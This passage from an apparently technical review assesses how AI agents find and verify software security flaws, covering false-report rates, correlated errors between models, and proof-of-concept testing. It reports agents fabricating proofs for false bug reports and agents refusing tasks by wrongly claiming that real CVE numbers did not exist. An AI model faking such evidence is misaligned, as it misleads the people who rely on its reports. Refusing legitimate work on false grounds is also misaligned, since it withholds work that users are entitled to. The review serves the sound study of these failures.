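The false-report rate also depends on what the finder sends to the check, so each rate applies only to the pairing of finder and check that produced it. In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the recheck the same but gave the finders longer instructions and a map of how Conduit's functions call one another. With GLM-5.1, an older model than the one in the table, confirmed security flaws rose from 30.5 to 42 per run, but so did the false-report rate, from 13.3% to 29.4%. With GPT-5.5, confirmed flaws stayed at 80 per run and the false-report rate fell from 10.0% to 5.3%.

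### What a single run misses

Two runs of the same model often found different flaws. GLM-5.3 found 127 security flaws in its first run and 115 in its second. Of the 160 distinct flaws, 82 appeared in both runs, an overlap of 0.51. Across the 24 configurations, this overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, and an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws its model found across both runs.

A configuration can find mostly the same flaws on each run and still miss most of the flaws in the code. The most consistent configuration used Gemma-4-31B, a small model from Google. It found 19 flaws in its first run and 23 in its second, including all of the first 19, but that is less than a tenth of the 265 flaws that all the configurations found together. GLM-5.3 had the widest coverage, and its two runs together found 60.4% of the total. Thirty-eight of the flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model.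 Conduit surely has flaws that no model reported, so the true coverage must be lower than these figures.

GLM-5.3's recheck discarded about 13% of the model's real findings, while its better run missed more than half of the known security flaws. For most of the audited models, a second scan or a different model would recover more flaws than a perfect verifier could. These two kinds of loss partly overlap, since a flaw can be missing from a run either because the finder overlooked it or because the recheck discarded it.

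All these results come from one codebase. The models also ran in different software: the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, the Claude models in Anthropic's own software, and many of the others in a minimal agent that can only issue commands. Small differences between models in the table could easily come from this software.

### Filtering the alerts of older scanners

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, studied a related task in which the correct labels are easier to establish. They asked language models whether alerts from rule-based scanners were real. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. They ran each model with a single prompt and also inside three agent programs (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), which differ in how freely the model can explore the code.

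The largest test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs written to evaluate scanners. Of these, 1,415 contain a planted flaw and 1,325 are sound. Four scanners together flagged 1,303 of the sound programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent did best at dismissing these false alerts, reducing the share of sound programs still flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%.

The same configuration wrongly dismissed 314 of the 1,411 flawed programs for which it completed a run, or about 22%. It dismissed 1.1% of the SQL injection flaws, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, and 2.4% of the flaws that let an attacker run system commands. But it dismissed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 84.5% of those with weak hashing. In an injection flaw, the model can trace the attacker's data through the code. Whether an old algorithm counts as a vulnerability depends on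 how strong it is and what it protects, and the model tended to dismiss such alerts as advice about good practice or to assume defences that didn't exist.

Results on real projects varied even more. Xiong and Zhang used 50 CodeQL alerts from open-source Java programs, 31 false and 19 real. One of them labelled nearly all of the alerts by hand. GPT-5 in OpenHands recognised 93.3% of the false alerts it judged, the highest rate in the test, but it also dismissed 12 real flaws and kept only 6. DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands dismissed no real flaws but recognised just 38.7% of the false alerts. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands recognised about two thirds of the false alerts and missed 2 of the 19 real flaws.

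A final test used 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, on code written after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. In SWE-agent, the model judged 48 correctly, dismissing one real flaw and keeping one false alert. From a single prompt, it recognised only 8 of the 22 false alerts, and again only 8 when it was given in advance the files the agent had opened. When the agent could not open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, mostly because it could no longer reach a verdict. The model evidently needs to be able to follow leads from one file to the next, as the verifier in the photo program did when it traced every caller.

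At least 12 of the 22 false alerts behind the near-perfect score claimed that a variable was never used, which a text search can settle. In one case, from the video player mpv, the variable appears on line 272 and the code uses it on line 336. A model's verdicts on such alerts are little evidence of how it would judge whether an attack is possible.

More freedom to explore can also make verdicts worse. DeepSeek Chat correctly cleared more of the OWASP programs that lacked the reported flaw when it worked from a single prompt than when it ran inside SWE-agent. It judged 145 programs correctly from the prompt but wrongly as an agent, and in all 145 it had changed a correct "false" to "real". Its explanations show that it called these alerts real because of unrelated weaknesses, such as an error message that revealed too much.

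Agarwal argues that filtering scanner alerts is a different problem from filtering a model's own findings. A scanner's alerts follow from fixed rules, while a model brings the same learned biases to finding a flaw and to checking that finding. Xiong and Zhang's numbers are therefore better evidence of which flaws are hard for models to judge than of how well a model judges its own findings.

### Judges that accept too readily

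Outside security, models used as judges are usually criticised for approving too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked good only because so little of the feedback, about 7.5%, was invalid.

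A security check with those rates would be nearly useless. With s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, it would reduce the 100 candidates in the earlier example to about 19 real and 60 false findings, and raise precision from 20% to 24%. Of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of bad feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of good feedback (83.8%).

A simple majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of them shared the same bias. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. This result supports rules like Agarwal's, where one good objection is enough, over a two-thirds vote. But the right number of vetoes depends on the judges, and finding that number requires human labels.

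These rates shouldn't be applied directly to current security tools. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and nobody had told them to assume that the feedback was wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges are less biased, but still biased. When two answers swapped places, a small model changed its verdict on which was better in 32% of cases, and the stronger models did so in 12% to 15%. A judge's accuracy can also depend on the evidence it is given. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judged attacks that had already been run, with the results in view, and reached 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall. The self-reviews of Conduit let through many false findings and discarded hundreds of real ones.

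A known bias can at least be corrected for. The share of candidates that pass a check, k, equals ps + (1 − p)f, so anyone who has measured s and f on labelled examples can work backwards to the share that is real:

p = (k − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, 34% of candidates pass, and (0.34 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) gives back the original 20%. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation. They estimated the error rates of all 14 judges from a few labelled sets, then predicted how much of another model's feedback was valid. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto rule. The method estimates an overall rate but doesn't identify which findings are real.

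It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every source of findings. Xiong and Zhang's results make that doubtful for security. Their best configuration kept 99% of the SQL injection flaws but under 16% of the weak hashing flaws, so an s measured on one mix of flaws would be badly wrong for another.

### A fresh look and a further look

Many of the tools in the previous section hide the finder's reasoning from the verifier. The most direct experiments on this idea are small, and Song has since withdrawn part of the result. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work that the model had produced in Korean (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Song planted five errors in each piece, and the same model then looked for errors, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which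 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| How the model reviewed the work | F1 |
|---|---|
| In a new session, seeing only the work | 28.6% |
| Once, in the original session | 27.1% |
| In a new session, seeing the original request as well | 23.8% |
| A second time, in the original session | 21.7% |

The paper's first version claimed that a review in a fresh session beat a single review in the original session. Song later found that in one of the three same-session review runs, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not be genuine model output. Without that run, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). A fresh review still clearly beats a second review in the same session, but that comparison is also flawed because the fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean.

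This weakens evidence that others have relied on. Agarwal, for example, cites the original result as direct evidence for giving reviewers a fresh context. The practice requires few resources and there is good reason to expect it to work, but nobody has yet published a measurement of how it affects security verdicts.

Repeating the review added more false alarms than correct findings in Song (2026), *More Rounds, More Noise*. A single fresh review found an average of 2.64 of the five planted errors and raised 5.23 false alarms. When the model instead asked questions about the work, received answers and reviewed it again, it found 3.03 errors but raised 8.47 false alarms, 62% more. With most of the obvious errors already reported, the model filled the later round with speculation and comments on style. Some reviewers also began to criticise the answers they had received instead of the work.

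Combining the findings of two independent reviews gave the lowest F1 in the study, 0.263, compared with 0.376 for a single review. A vote that counted only the errors reported by at least two of three independent reviews gave the highest, 0.393. The gain over a single review is small, and Song tested the vote's significance only against the version with questions and answers.

These reviewers were searching for errors, so every extra round gave them another chance to invent one. A verifier that must rule on a fixed list of candidates can't add invented errors to it. The result is a warning more about repeated searches, including the extra searching that Claude Security does at high effort, than about panels of verifiers. It also fits the evidence from Conduit, where further runs found more real flaws but each added its own false reports. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, recalculated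 the scores from the first experiment's records and no longer relies on the conclusions of either earlier paper.

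## What does a second model catch, and when do models agree on a mistake?

A fresh copy of the finder model starts without the finder's reasoning, but it had the same training. If that training made the finder wrong about how a library works, the copy is probably wrong about it too. Cross-model checking uses a model from another developer or model family, on the assumption that it learned different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same findings.

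### Cloudflare's two models

Cloudflare runs its search for flaws on one model and its triage on another. It argues that the second model brings different training to each finding and so acts as an "unbiased, adversarial third party". It also wants to be able to replace either model, because a provider can change how a model behaves even within one version. By June 2026, the two systems had produced these totals:

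| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the discovery system | 20,799 |
| Survivors of that system's validation step | 12,057 |
| Shared pool, including findings from another tool | 13,841 |
| Duplicates in the pool | 5,442 |
| Misdirected or low-risk findings in the pool | 1,154 |
| Findings sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

The largest cut happens before the second model reviews any findings. Inside the discovery system, ordinary code checks that the cited files exist, and then a separate agent, running on the same model as the finder, tries to disprove the finding. This stage removed 8,742 candidates, including duplicates and findings that still needed to be reproduced by hand, as well as those the agent disproved.

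The second model removes duplicates and judges the remaining findings. It can search Cloudflare's wiki, tickets and configuration to learn whether the flawed code runs in production, and it checks whether the flaw still exists in the latest version. Cloudflare describes the 1,154 findings it set aside as filed against the wrong code, latent, or suggestions for extra protection. Most of those could be accurate about the code, so the totals don't show how many false claims the second model caught. They also can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of giving it extra information.

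Surviving validation also doesn't prove that a finding is real. The 7,245 findings are those the system did not reject, and the totals don't include the engineers' own verdicts. Cloudflare does require a working proof of concept for each confirmed finding, which is stronger evidence than a second opinion. Over time, the share of candidates rejected at the first validation step fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to giving the finders better background information. That is plausible, but the rate would also have fallen if the verifier had become more lenient.

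### Microsoft's auditors and debaters

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, combines different models in one pipeline. Microsoft's announcement, *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026), describes more than 100 specialised agents. "Auditors" read the code and propose findings, and "debaters" argue for and against each one, focusing on whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Other agents merge duplicates and, where the type of flaw allows it, build and run an input that triggers it. A leading model does the heaviest reasoning, smaller models handle high-volume debates cheaply, and a second leading model provides an independent second opinion. In September 2026, Microsoft brought the system to its cloud for US government agencies (Phillips, 2026, *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*).

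When an auditor reports a flaw and a debater can't refute it, Microsoft treats the finding as more credible. This is sound if the debater would usually refute a false finding. But a debater that shares the auditor's mistake will also fail to refute the finding, and Microsoft will then treat a false finding as more credible.

Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver that the company uses in job interviews for security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, including errors in memory handling and locking. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms.

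That is an impressive result on unfamiliar code, but it comes from one run on one driver. Even if the 21 flaws were a random sample, a system that finds only 87% of such flaws would find all 21 about one time in twenty. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review. And because the test ran the whole pipeline at once, we can't tell what the second model contributed.

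Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It rediscovered 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all 7 in the other. Microsoft cautions that these figures don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. Microsoft attributes part of the 96% to an add-on that its engineers wrote for that component, which can construct the log files that trigger such flaws.

Microsoft's later *Beyond the benchmark* gives more detail on the debaters by examining MDASH's failures on CyberGym. In this public test, a system receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. MDASH failed 52 of 1,507 tasks. In 34 of them it couldn't build a working attack, and in 8 the auditors missed the flaw. In the other 10, the auditors found the flaw but the validation stage rejected it as a false positive.

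Ten wrong rejections in 1,507 tasks is low, but the score counted any crash, so this number would miss any case where MDASH rejected the right finding and still passed by crashing the program another way. CyberGym also contains only real flaws, so it can't measure how many false findings the debaters let through.

In one of the ten cases, the auditor correctly found that the program used memory after freeing it, but described the danger only as a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" it. The validation stage found no definite path to that outcome and rejected the finding. When Microsoft reran the task with newer models, GPT-5.5 cited the exact line that freed the memory, which gave the validation stage something concrete to check. The improvement came from a better-written finding, which is a problem for tools that give the verifier only a short claim.

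A "multi-model" system also doesn't necessarily have different model families check each other. In that rerun, OpenAI models did all the preparation, scanning and validation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only built the attacks. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) lists three OpenAI models as the previous best line-up. The new line-up sends up to 90% of tasks to a small Microsoft model and the hardest ones to GPT-5.4. This halves the cost, but dividing work by difficulty doesn't guarantee that a finding and its check go to different families.

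The new line-up scored 96% on CyberGym when any crash counted, 90.4% when at least one of its inputs had to trigger the known flaw, and 86.3% when it had to choose a single input to submit. The gap between the last two figures is a limited measure of how well the system judges its own candidates.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose that two checks each pass a false finding with probability f. Count a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0. Each check's score then has a mean of f and a variance of f(1 − f). If the correlation between the two scores is r, their covariance is r·f(1 − f), and the chance that both checks pass the finding is the product of the means plus the covariance:

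P(both pass) = f² + r·f(1 − f)

If each check passes 20% of false findings (f = 0.2), two independent checks (r = 0) both pass 4% of them. At r = 0.5 they both pass 12%, three times as many. At r = 1 the second check always repeats the first one's verdict, so 20% get through, the same as with a single check.

Dividing by f gives the second check's error rate on the false findings that reach it, which is f + r(1 − f). At r = 0.5, a verifier that passes one false finding in five when tested alone (f = 0.2) will pass three in five of those the first check has already passed. A low error rate on raw candidates is therefore a poor guide to a model's performance as a second check.

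Correlation has one benefit. A real finding also has to pass both checks, and the same formula with s, the share of real findings that each check keeps, shows that correlated checks discard fewer of them. The earlier example had 100 candidates, 20 of them real, and a check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Adding a second check of the same quality gives these results:

| Correlation between the checks | Real findings kept (of 20) | False findings kept (of 80) | Precision |
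|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16.2 | 3.2 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 17.1 | 9.6 | 64% |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 18.0 | 16.0 | 53% |

Most of the loss comes early. Even a correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the number of false findings that get through.

### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers tried a similar idea on ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. The method assumes that different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, each version ran a million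 automated tests. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Some proponents of N-version programming still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) then studied the underlying faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures. Giving one model several roles or prompts looks like a similarly minor difference. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with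 the method again, now that language models make extra versions cheap.

Language models also share mistakes across developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so people who got a question wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time.

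The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as r in the formula, because r depends on how often both models are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a finding is real, two models that are both wrong always agree. The result still suggests that models often go wrong for the same reasons.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the dataset. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. So the most accurate models, which a security team would most like to pair, make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may overlap the most.

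Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation that the formula needs, though on another task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

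effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a panel of nine judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of two to 1.4. Adding judges can't raise that number above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

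Some of these "errors" are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. Whether a length check exists at line 88 is less open to dispute. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found similar numbers in a different field. It used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, and their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

The correlation between models in error-hunting, which is closer to security work, can be estimated from Song's cross-model experiment. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of 150 planted errors in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64 with the same instructions. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviewers with the same scores would have found about 96. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31. An automatic matcher decided which errors counted as found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

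Applying the figures from *SynthAVE* to the example, a second check would bring precision to roughly 63% with a model from the same family and 69% with one from another family. If the checks were truly independent, precision would reach about 84%. If the same pattern holds for security findings as for product labels, switching families provides only part of the gain expected from an independent check.

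### What another family caught

Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote provides direct evidence from security work. It gives a critic from a different model family only a summary of each surviving candidate finding and the places in the code to start reading. If the critic refutes part of a claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage for repair.

The critic reviewed only findings that had passed every earlier stage, and it rejected about five false ones, a small part of the roughly 135 rejections overall. About 36 candidates survived to the end. If the critic reviewed all of them, it rejected about one in eight of the findings it received, and each rejected finding might otherwise have reached a maintainer.

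In the campaign on libfuse, a library that lets ordinary programs provide file systems, the second model family also reviewed 19 proposed fixes that Claude models had approved and found errors in three. It reported three bugs that the Claude models had missed. Running more Claude agents did not find these errors or bugs.

These numbers are small and come from a single operator's changing setup. Besides belonging to a different model family, the critic came last, had less context and ran in different software from the earlier reviewers. A new Claude agent under the same conditions might have caught some of the same errors. Still, a second check is meant to catch mistakes in fixes that several reviewers have approved, and this one did so with little extra work.

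### Ten reviewers and a flaw that did not exist

Agarwal's worst failure came in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents worked on the first campaign there, and they reported a padding oracle in the code that handles CMS, a format for encrypted messages. Padding is filler that brings a message up to a standard length. A padding oracle is a program that rejects altered messages but reacts differently when their padding is valid. An attacker who sends many altered messages and watches the reactions can gradually work out what was encrypted. The agents reported a variety named after the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher.

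Ten agents assigned to review this finding, including an arbiter from a more capable model tier, all endorsed it with a severity of 5.9. Then a separate agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that used a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have no difference to observe.

The agents had all assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real message key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key, which fails the next integrity check just as invalid padding does.

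If the ten reviewers had been independent and each had a one-in-five chance of passing a false finding, all ten would have passed it about once in ten million cases. Their agreement makes sense only if they shared the assumption. An eleventh reviewer with the same belief would not have changed the result. A model from another family might have questioned the assumption, but it is a natural one to make from reading the code, and it was the test that settled whether the finding was real.

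A reviewer using the same model family corrected the byte-order mistake that three agents shared in the wolfSSL case, so it is not evidence that switching families helps.

Agents can also agree to reject a real finding, as they did when they all overestimated the file size needed to trigger the lcms2 overflow. In the formula's terms, their errors were correlated. A rule that rejected any finding with enough votes against it would have discarded this flaw with high confidence.

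In a related project on the C++ language standard, several agents from one model family confirmed a "defect" that the standard's designers had chosen deliberately. The explanation appeared only in a list of changes between drafts, which the agents did not have. The remedy was to find that list, since a model from another family could easily have made the same mistake without it.

Agarwal concludes from such cases that unanimity shouldn't raise confidence at all. Kohli's larger dataset suggests that it should, but by less than if the judges were independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. A tool that multiplies its reviewers' error rates together will therefore report more confidence than the evidence justifies.

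### A different model or a better one

Choosing a verifier from another family can mean settling for a weaker model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, studied this trade-off in systems where several models draft an answer and another model combines the drafts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, combining drafts from six different models scored 59.1, while combining six drafts from the strongest of those models, a method called Self-MoA, scored 65.7. On its own, the strongest model scored 53.1 and the weakest 25.4, so the mixed group included much poorer drafts. In more than 200 further experiments, both quality and diversity helped, but quality mattered more.

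Combining drafts is a different task from judging a finding. A poor draft can lower the quality of the final answer, while a poor verifier does harm by approving false findings or rejecting real ones. The trade-off still appears in the arithmetic. When two checks have different pass rates, f₁ and f₂, the formula becomes:

P(both pass) = f₁f₂ + r·√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂))

Suppose the first check passes 20% of false findings. A second check by a stronger model from the same family passes 10%, and the correlation between the two checks' errors is 0.5. Together they let through 8% of false findings. A weaker model from another family that passes 40% would match this only if its errors were independent of the first check's. At a correlation of 0.3, the pair would let through about 14%.

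Song's experiment also makes it hard to separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where that comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. Much of the apparent gain from mixing models could therefore come from adding a stronger reviewer.

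The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher overall than a fresh review by Claude. When Claude reviewed its own work, its F1 score was 40.7% on code, higher than every outside model's, but 24.5% on written tutorials, lower than all six outside configurations'. Each category had only ten pieces of work, and Song didn't test these differences for significance, but the results give no reason to assume that an outside model reviews code better.

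As a further check, Song reanalysed public data in which older models had looked for errors in 900 responses. Replacing one of two reviews by the same model with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of errors found by only 0.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Where the swap increased the number of errors found, it also increased false alarms, as a reviewer that flags errors more readily would.

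Evidence from security studies is limited. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a system in which three DeepSeek-V3 agents looked for flaws and Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run on a local machine, checked their findings. The verifier improved precision, but many false alarms on sound code remained. The result shows that a small model can be of some use as a verifier, which fits the fact that checking a specific claim is usually easier than finding it. It doesn't show that using a different model family helped, since a DeepSeek verifier might have done just as well.

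Song also had three models from different families audit two small C libraries, each from the viewpoint of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. The overlap between two models' findings averaged 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Between one model's findings from two viewpoints, it averaged 0.23, so changing the model varied the findings more than changing the prompted viewpoint did. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and two lists of false alarms would also overlap very little.

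That experiment is about searching for flaws, as are Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures on flaws that only one model found. The case for using several model families is better supported for searching than for verifying. A finder from another family can find real flaws that the others miss, even if it is weaker overall, and a later step can remove its mistakes, but usually no later step corrects a verifier's wrong rejections.

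Outside reviewers also make mistakes of their own. In Song's experiment, a keyword search classed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms as gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool did not exist when the model that wrote the material had used it correctly. Agarwal ran into the same problem when agents refused tasks, insisting that certain genuine CVE numbers did not exist. Even a fully independent verifier could reject a real flaw in a function that is newer than its training data. It would need the current source and documentation to find out that the function exists.

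## What does running the code settle?

Several reviewers can misread the same code in the same way, as ten of Agarwal's agents did with OpenSSL. Running the program avoids this problem because its behaviour doesn't depend on how a reviewer interprets the code. The photo program would copy 300 bytes into a space for 256 whether or not a reviewer noticed the missing check.

A test needs an input that triggers the flaw and a reliable way to recognise the effect. A sound test that succeeds shows that the flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the tester built the wrong attack. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) include this asymmetry in their problem definition in *AnyPoC*, where a valid proof of concept implies that a report is true but the lack of one doesn't imply that it is false.

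### Recognising a successful attack

A memory error doesn't always crash a program. The photo program might overwrite 44 neighbouring bytes and keep running. Developers can compile it with a detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks around memory accesses, stops the program when one goes out of bounds and reports the line responsible. To test the finding, an agent would make a picture that declares 300 bytes, put it in a folder and import the folder as a user would. If the finding is right, the detector stops the program at line 212 of image.c.

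Many flaws in web applications don't corrupt memory, so a tester needs another sign that an attack worked. XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for attacking software with the owner's permission, uses planted secrets, a method Dolan-Gavitt described at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Someone hides a random string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it, such as in a file on the server, a database record or a web server on the internal network. If an agent returns the string, it must have got past a defence. Ordinary code checks whether the string matches, so the check doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

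According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the test system receives only the secret's location and its hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the secret but impractical to reverse. The system can therefore check an answer without having the secret itself. The secret must also be inaccessible to the test account. If it is in a public field, an agent can find it without exploiting anything.

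Testers can't plant secrets in systems they don't control, so for those systems XBOW's agents have to supply evidence that ordinary code can check. For a suspected SQL injection, the agent provides two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time.

Dolan-Gavitt describes a trade-off in how much evidence to demand, using the example of a flaw that lets outsiders read any file on a server. Accepting one request that returns the system's password file lets through more false positives, while demanding a script that can fetch any named file misses more real flaws. With validators of these kinds, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities in software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, and 22 had CVE numbers by the time of the talk.

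A third approach runs the same test before and after a repair. The test should fail on the flawed version and pass on the fixed one. Cloudflare requires both results before a patch from its automated fixer can go forward, and a person must still review the patch. In the photo program, the test would import the oversized picture and pass only if the detector reported nothing. It would fail now and pass once the folder import used the header check. It would also pass if someone removed the import feature, so a developer has to read the patch as well as the test result.

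Running the code can show a slowdown as well as a crash or a theft. In one of Zhao's cases, Firefox gave the right answer but took a slow route to it. The proof timed two nearly identical calculations, which took 165 and 5 milliseconds.

### Firefox's self-testing agents

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, first asked older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read its riskiest code, but got too many false positives to use the method widely. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits the later improvement to agents that can write and run their own tests, as well as to better models. It built the agent system on its existing infrastructure for fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks.

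Each agent works in a temporary virtual machine on one target file. It is in effect told that the code contains a bug and asked to find it and build a test case. That wording would be risky for a model that only reads code, since models tend to report bugs when asked for them, but this agent also has to trigger the bug. The rest of the pipeline removes duplicates and passes the results to Mozilla's engineers.

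Some of the tests were elaborate. One imitated a malicious server by intercepting the browser's requests for internet addresses. Another sent thousands of certificate fingerprints to lengthen the interval in which a timing error could occur.

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's own engineers fixed the bugs, which is much better evidence that they were real than a model's verdict. But Mozilla doesn't say how many reports its engineers rejected, so the pipeline's precision is unknown. It also didn't test the new models without the ability to run code, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from running code.

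Mozilla generally doesn't build a full attack to decide how serious a bug is. It rates a bug high if AddressSanitizer reports certain memory errors, because it assumes that someone could exploit any of them with enough effort. This keeps Mozilla from underrating a dangerous bug just because nobody has worked out an attack yet. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that an attacker can take over Firefox. In most cases an attacker would have to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence.

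### Codex Security and its percentages

OpenAI's Codex Security, known as Aardvark until March 2026, also tries to reproduce the flaws it finds. According to OpenAI, it reads the whole repository to write a threat model, then scans the project's history and each new change. It tries to trigger likely flaws in isolation and keeps the commands it ran and their output as evidence.

Sometimes the system extracts a small piece of code and fuzzes it alone. This is quicker than running the whole application, but the extract may leave out a defence. The photo program's copying function would overflow on any oversized picture if tested alone, even though the header check protects two of the three routes to it. OpenAI regards an attack on the complete program, from start to finish, as the best proof.

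At the launch of Codex Security, OpenAI announced that repeated scans had cut noise by 84% in one case, in addition to the drop of more than half in false positives. Without the starting rates, a buyer can't work out from these reductions how many reports will be wrong. Suppose a tool reports 100 real flaws and 1,000 false ones. An 84% cut in the false reports leaves 160, so only 38% of the remaining findings are real. If the tool had started with 50 false reports, the same cut would leave 8, and 93% of the remaining findings would be real.

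A relative reduction also doesn't show how many real findings were removed along with the noise. Aardvark had earlier found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but OpenAI didn't repeat that measurement when it reported the reductions.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives absolute figures from a later search of the company's own systems. OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of the findings by running the software, and reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this step. If that rate refers to the reproduced findings, 195 out of every 1,000 findings would reproduce, and one or two of those would be false. That is a very low error rate, but OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings or explain how it decided which were false. The figures also don't show how many of the other 805 were real.

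OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the tool had scanned more than 30 million code changes by June 2026. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had automatically classed at least another 500,000 as fixed. Developers rewrite code for many reasons, so these counts, especially the automatic one, are weak evidence of how many findings were real.

### Proofs that prove the wrong thing

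An agent told to produce a proof will often produce something that only looks like one. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 96 true bug reports and 96 false ones from seven large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For each report, the agent had to build a working proof or state that it couldn't. People then checked the proofs. Zhao and colleagues' own system, AnyPoC, runs on top of the same agents and checks their work.

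| System | False reports "proved" (of 96) | True reports validly proved (of 96) | True reports given up on (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 92 | 43 | 2 |
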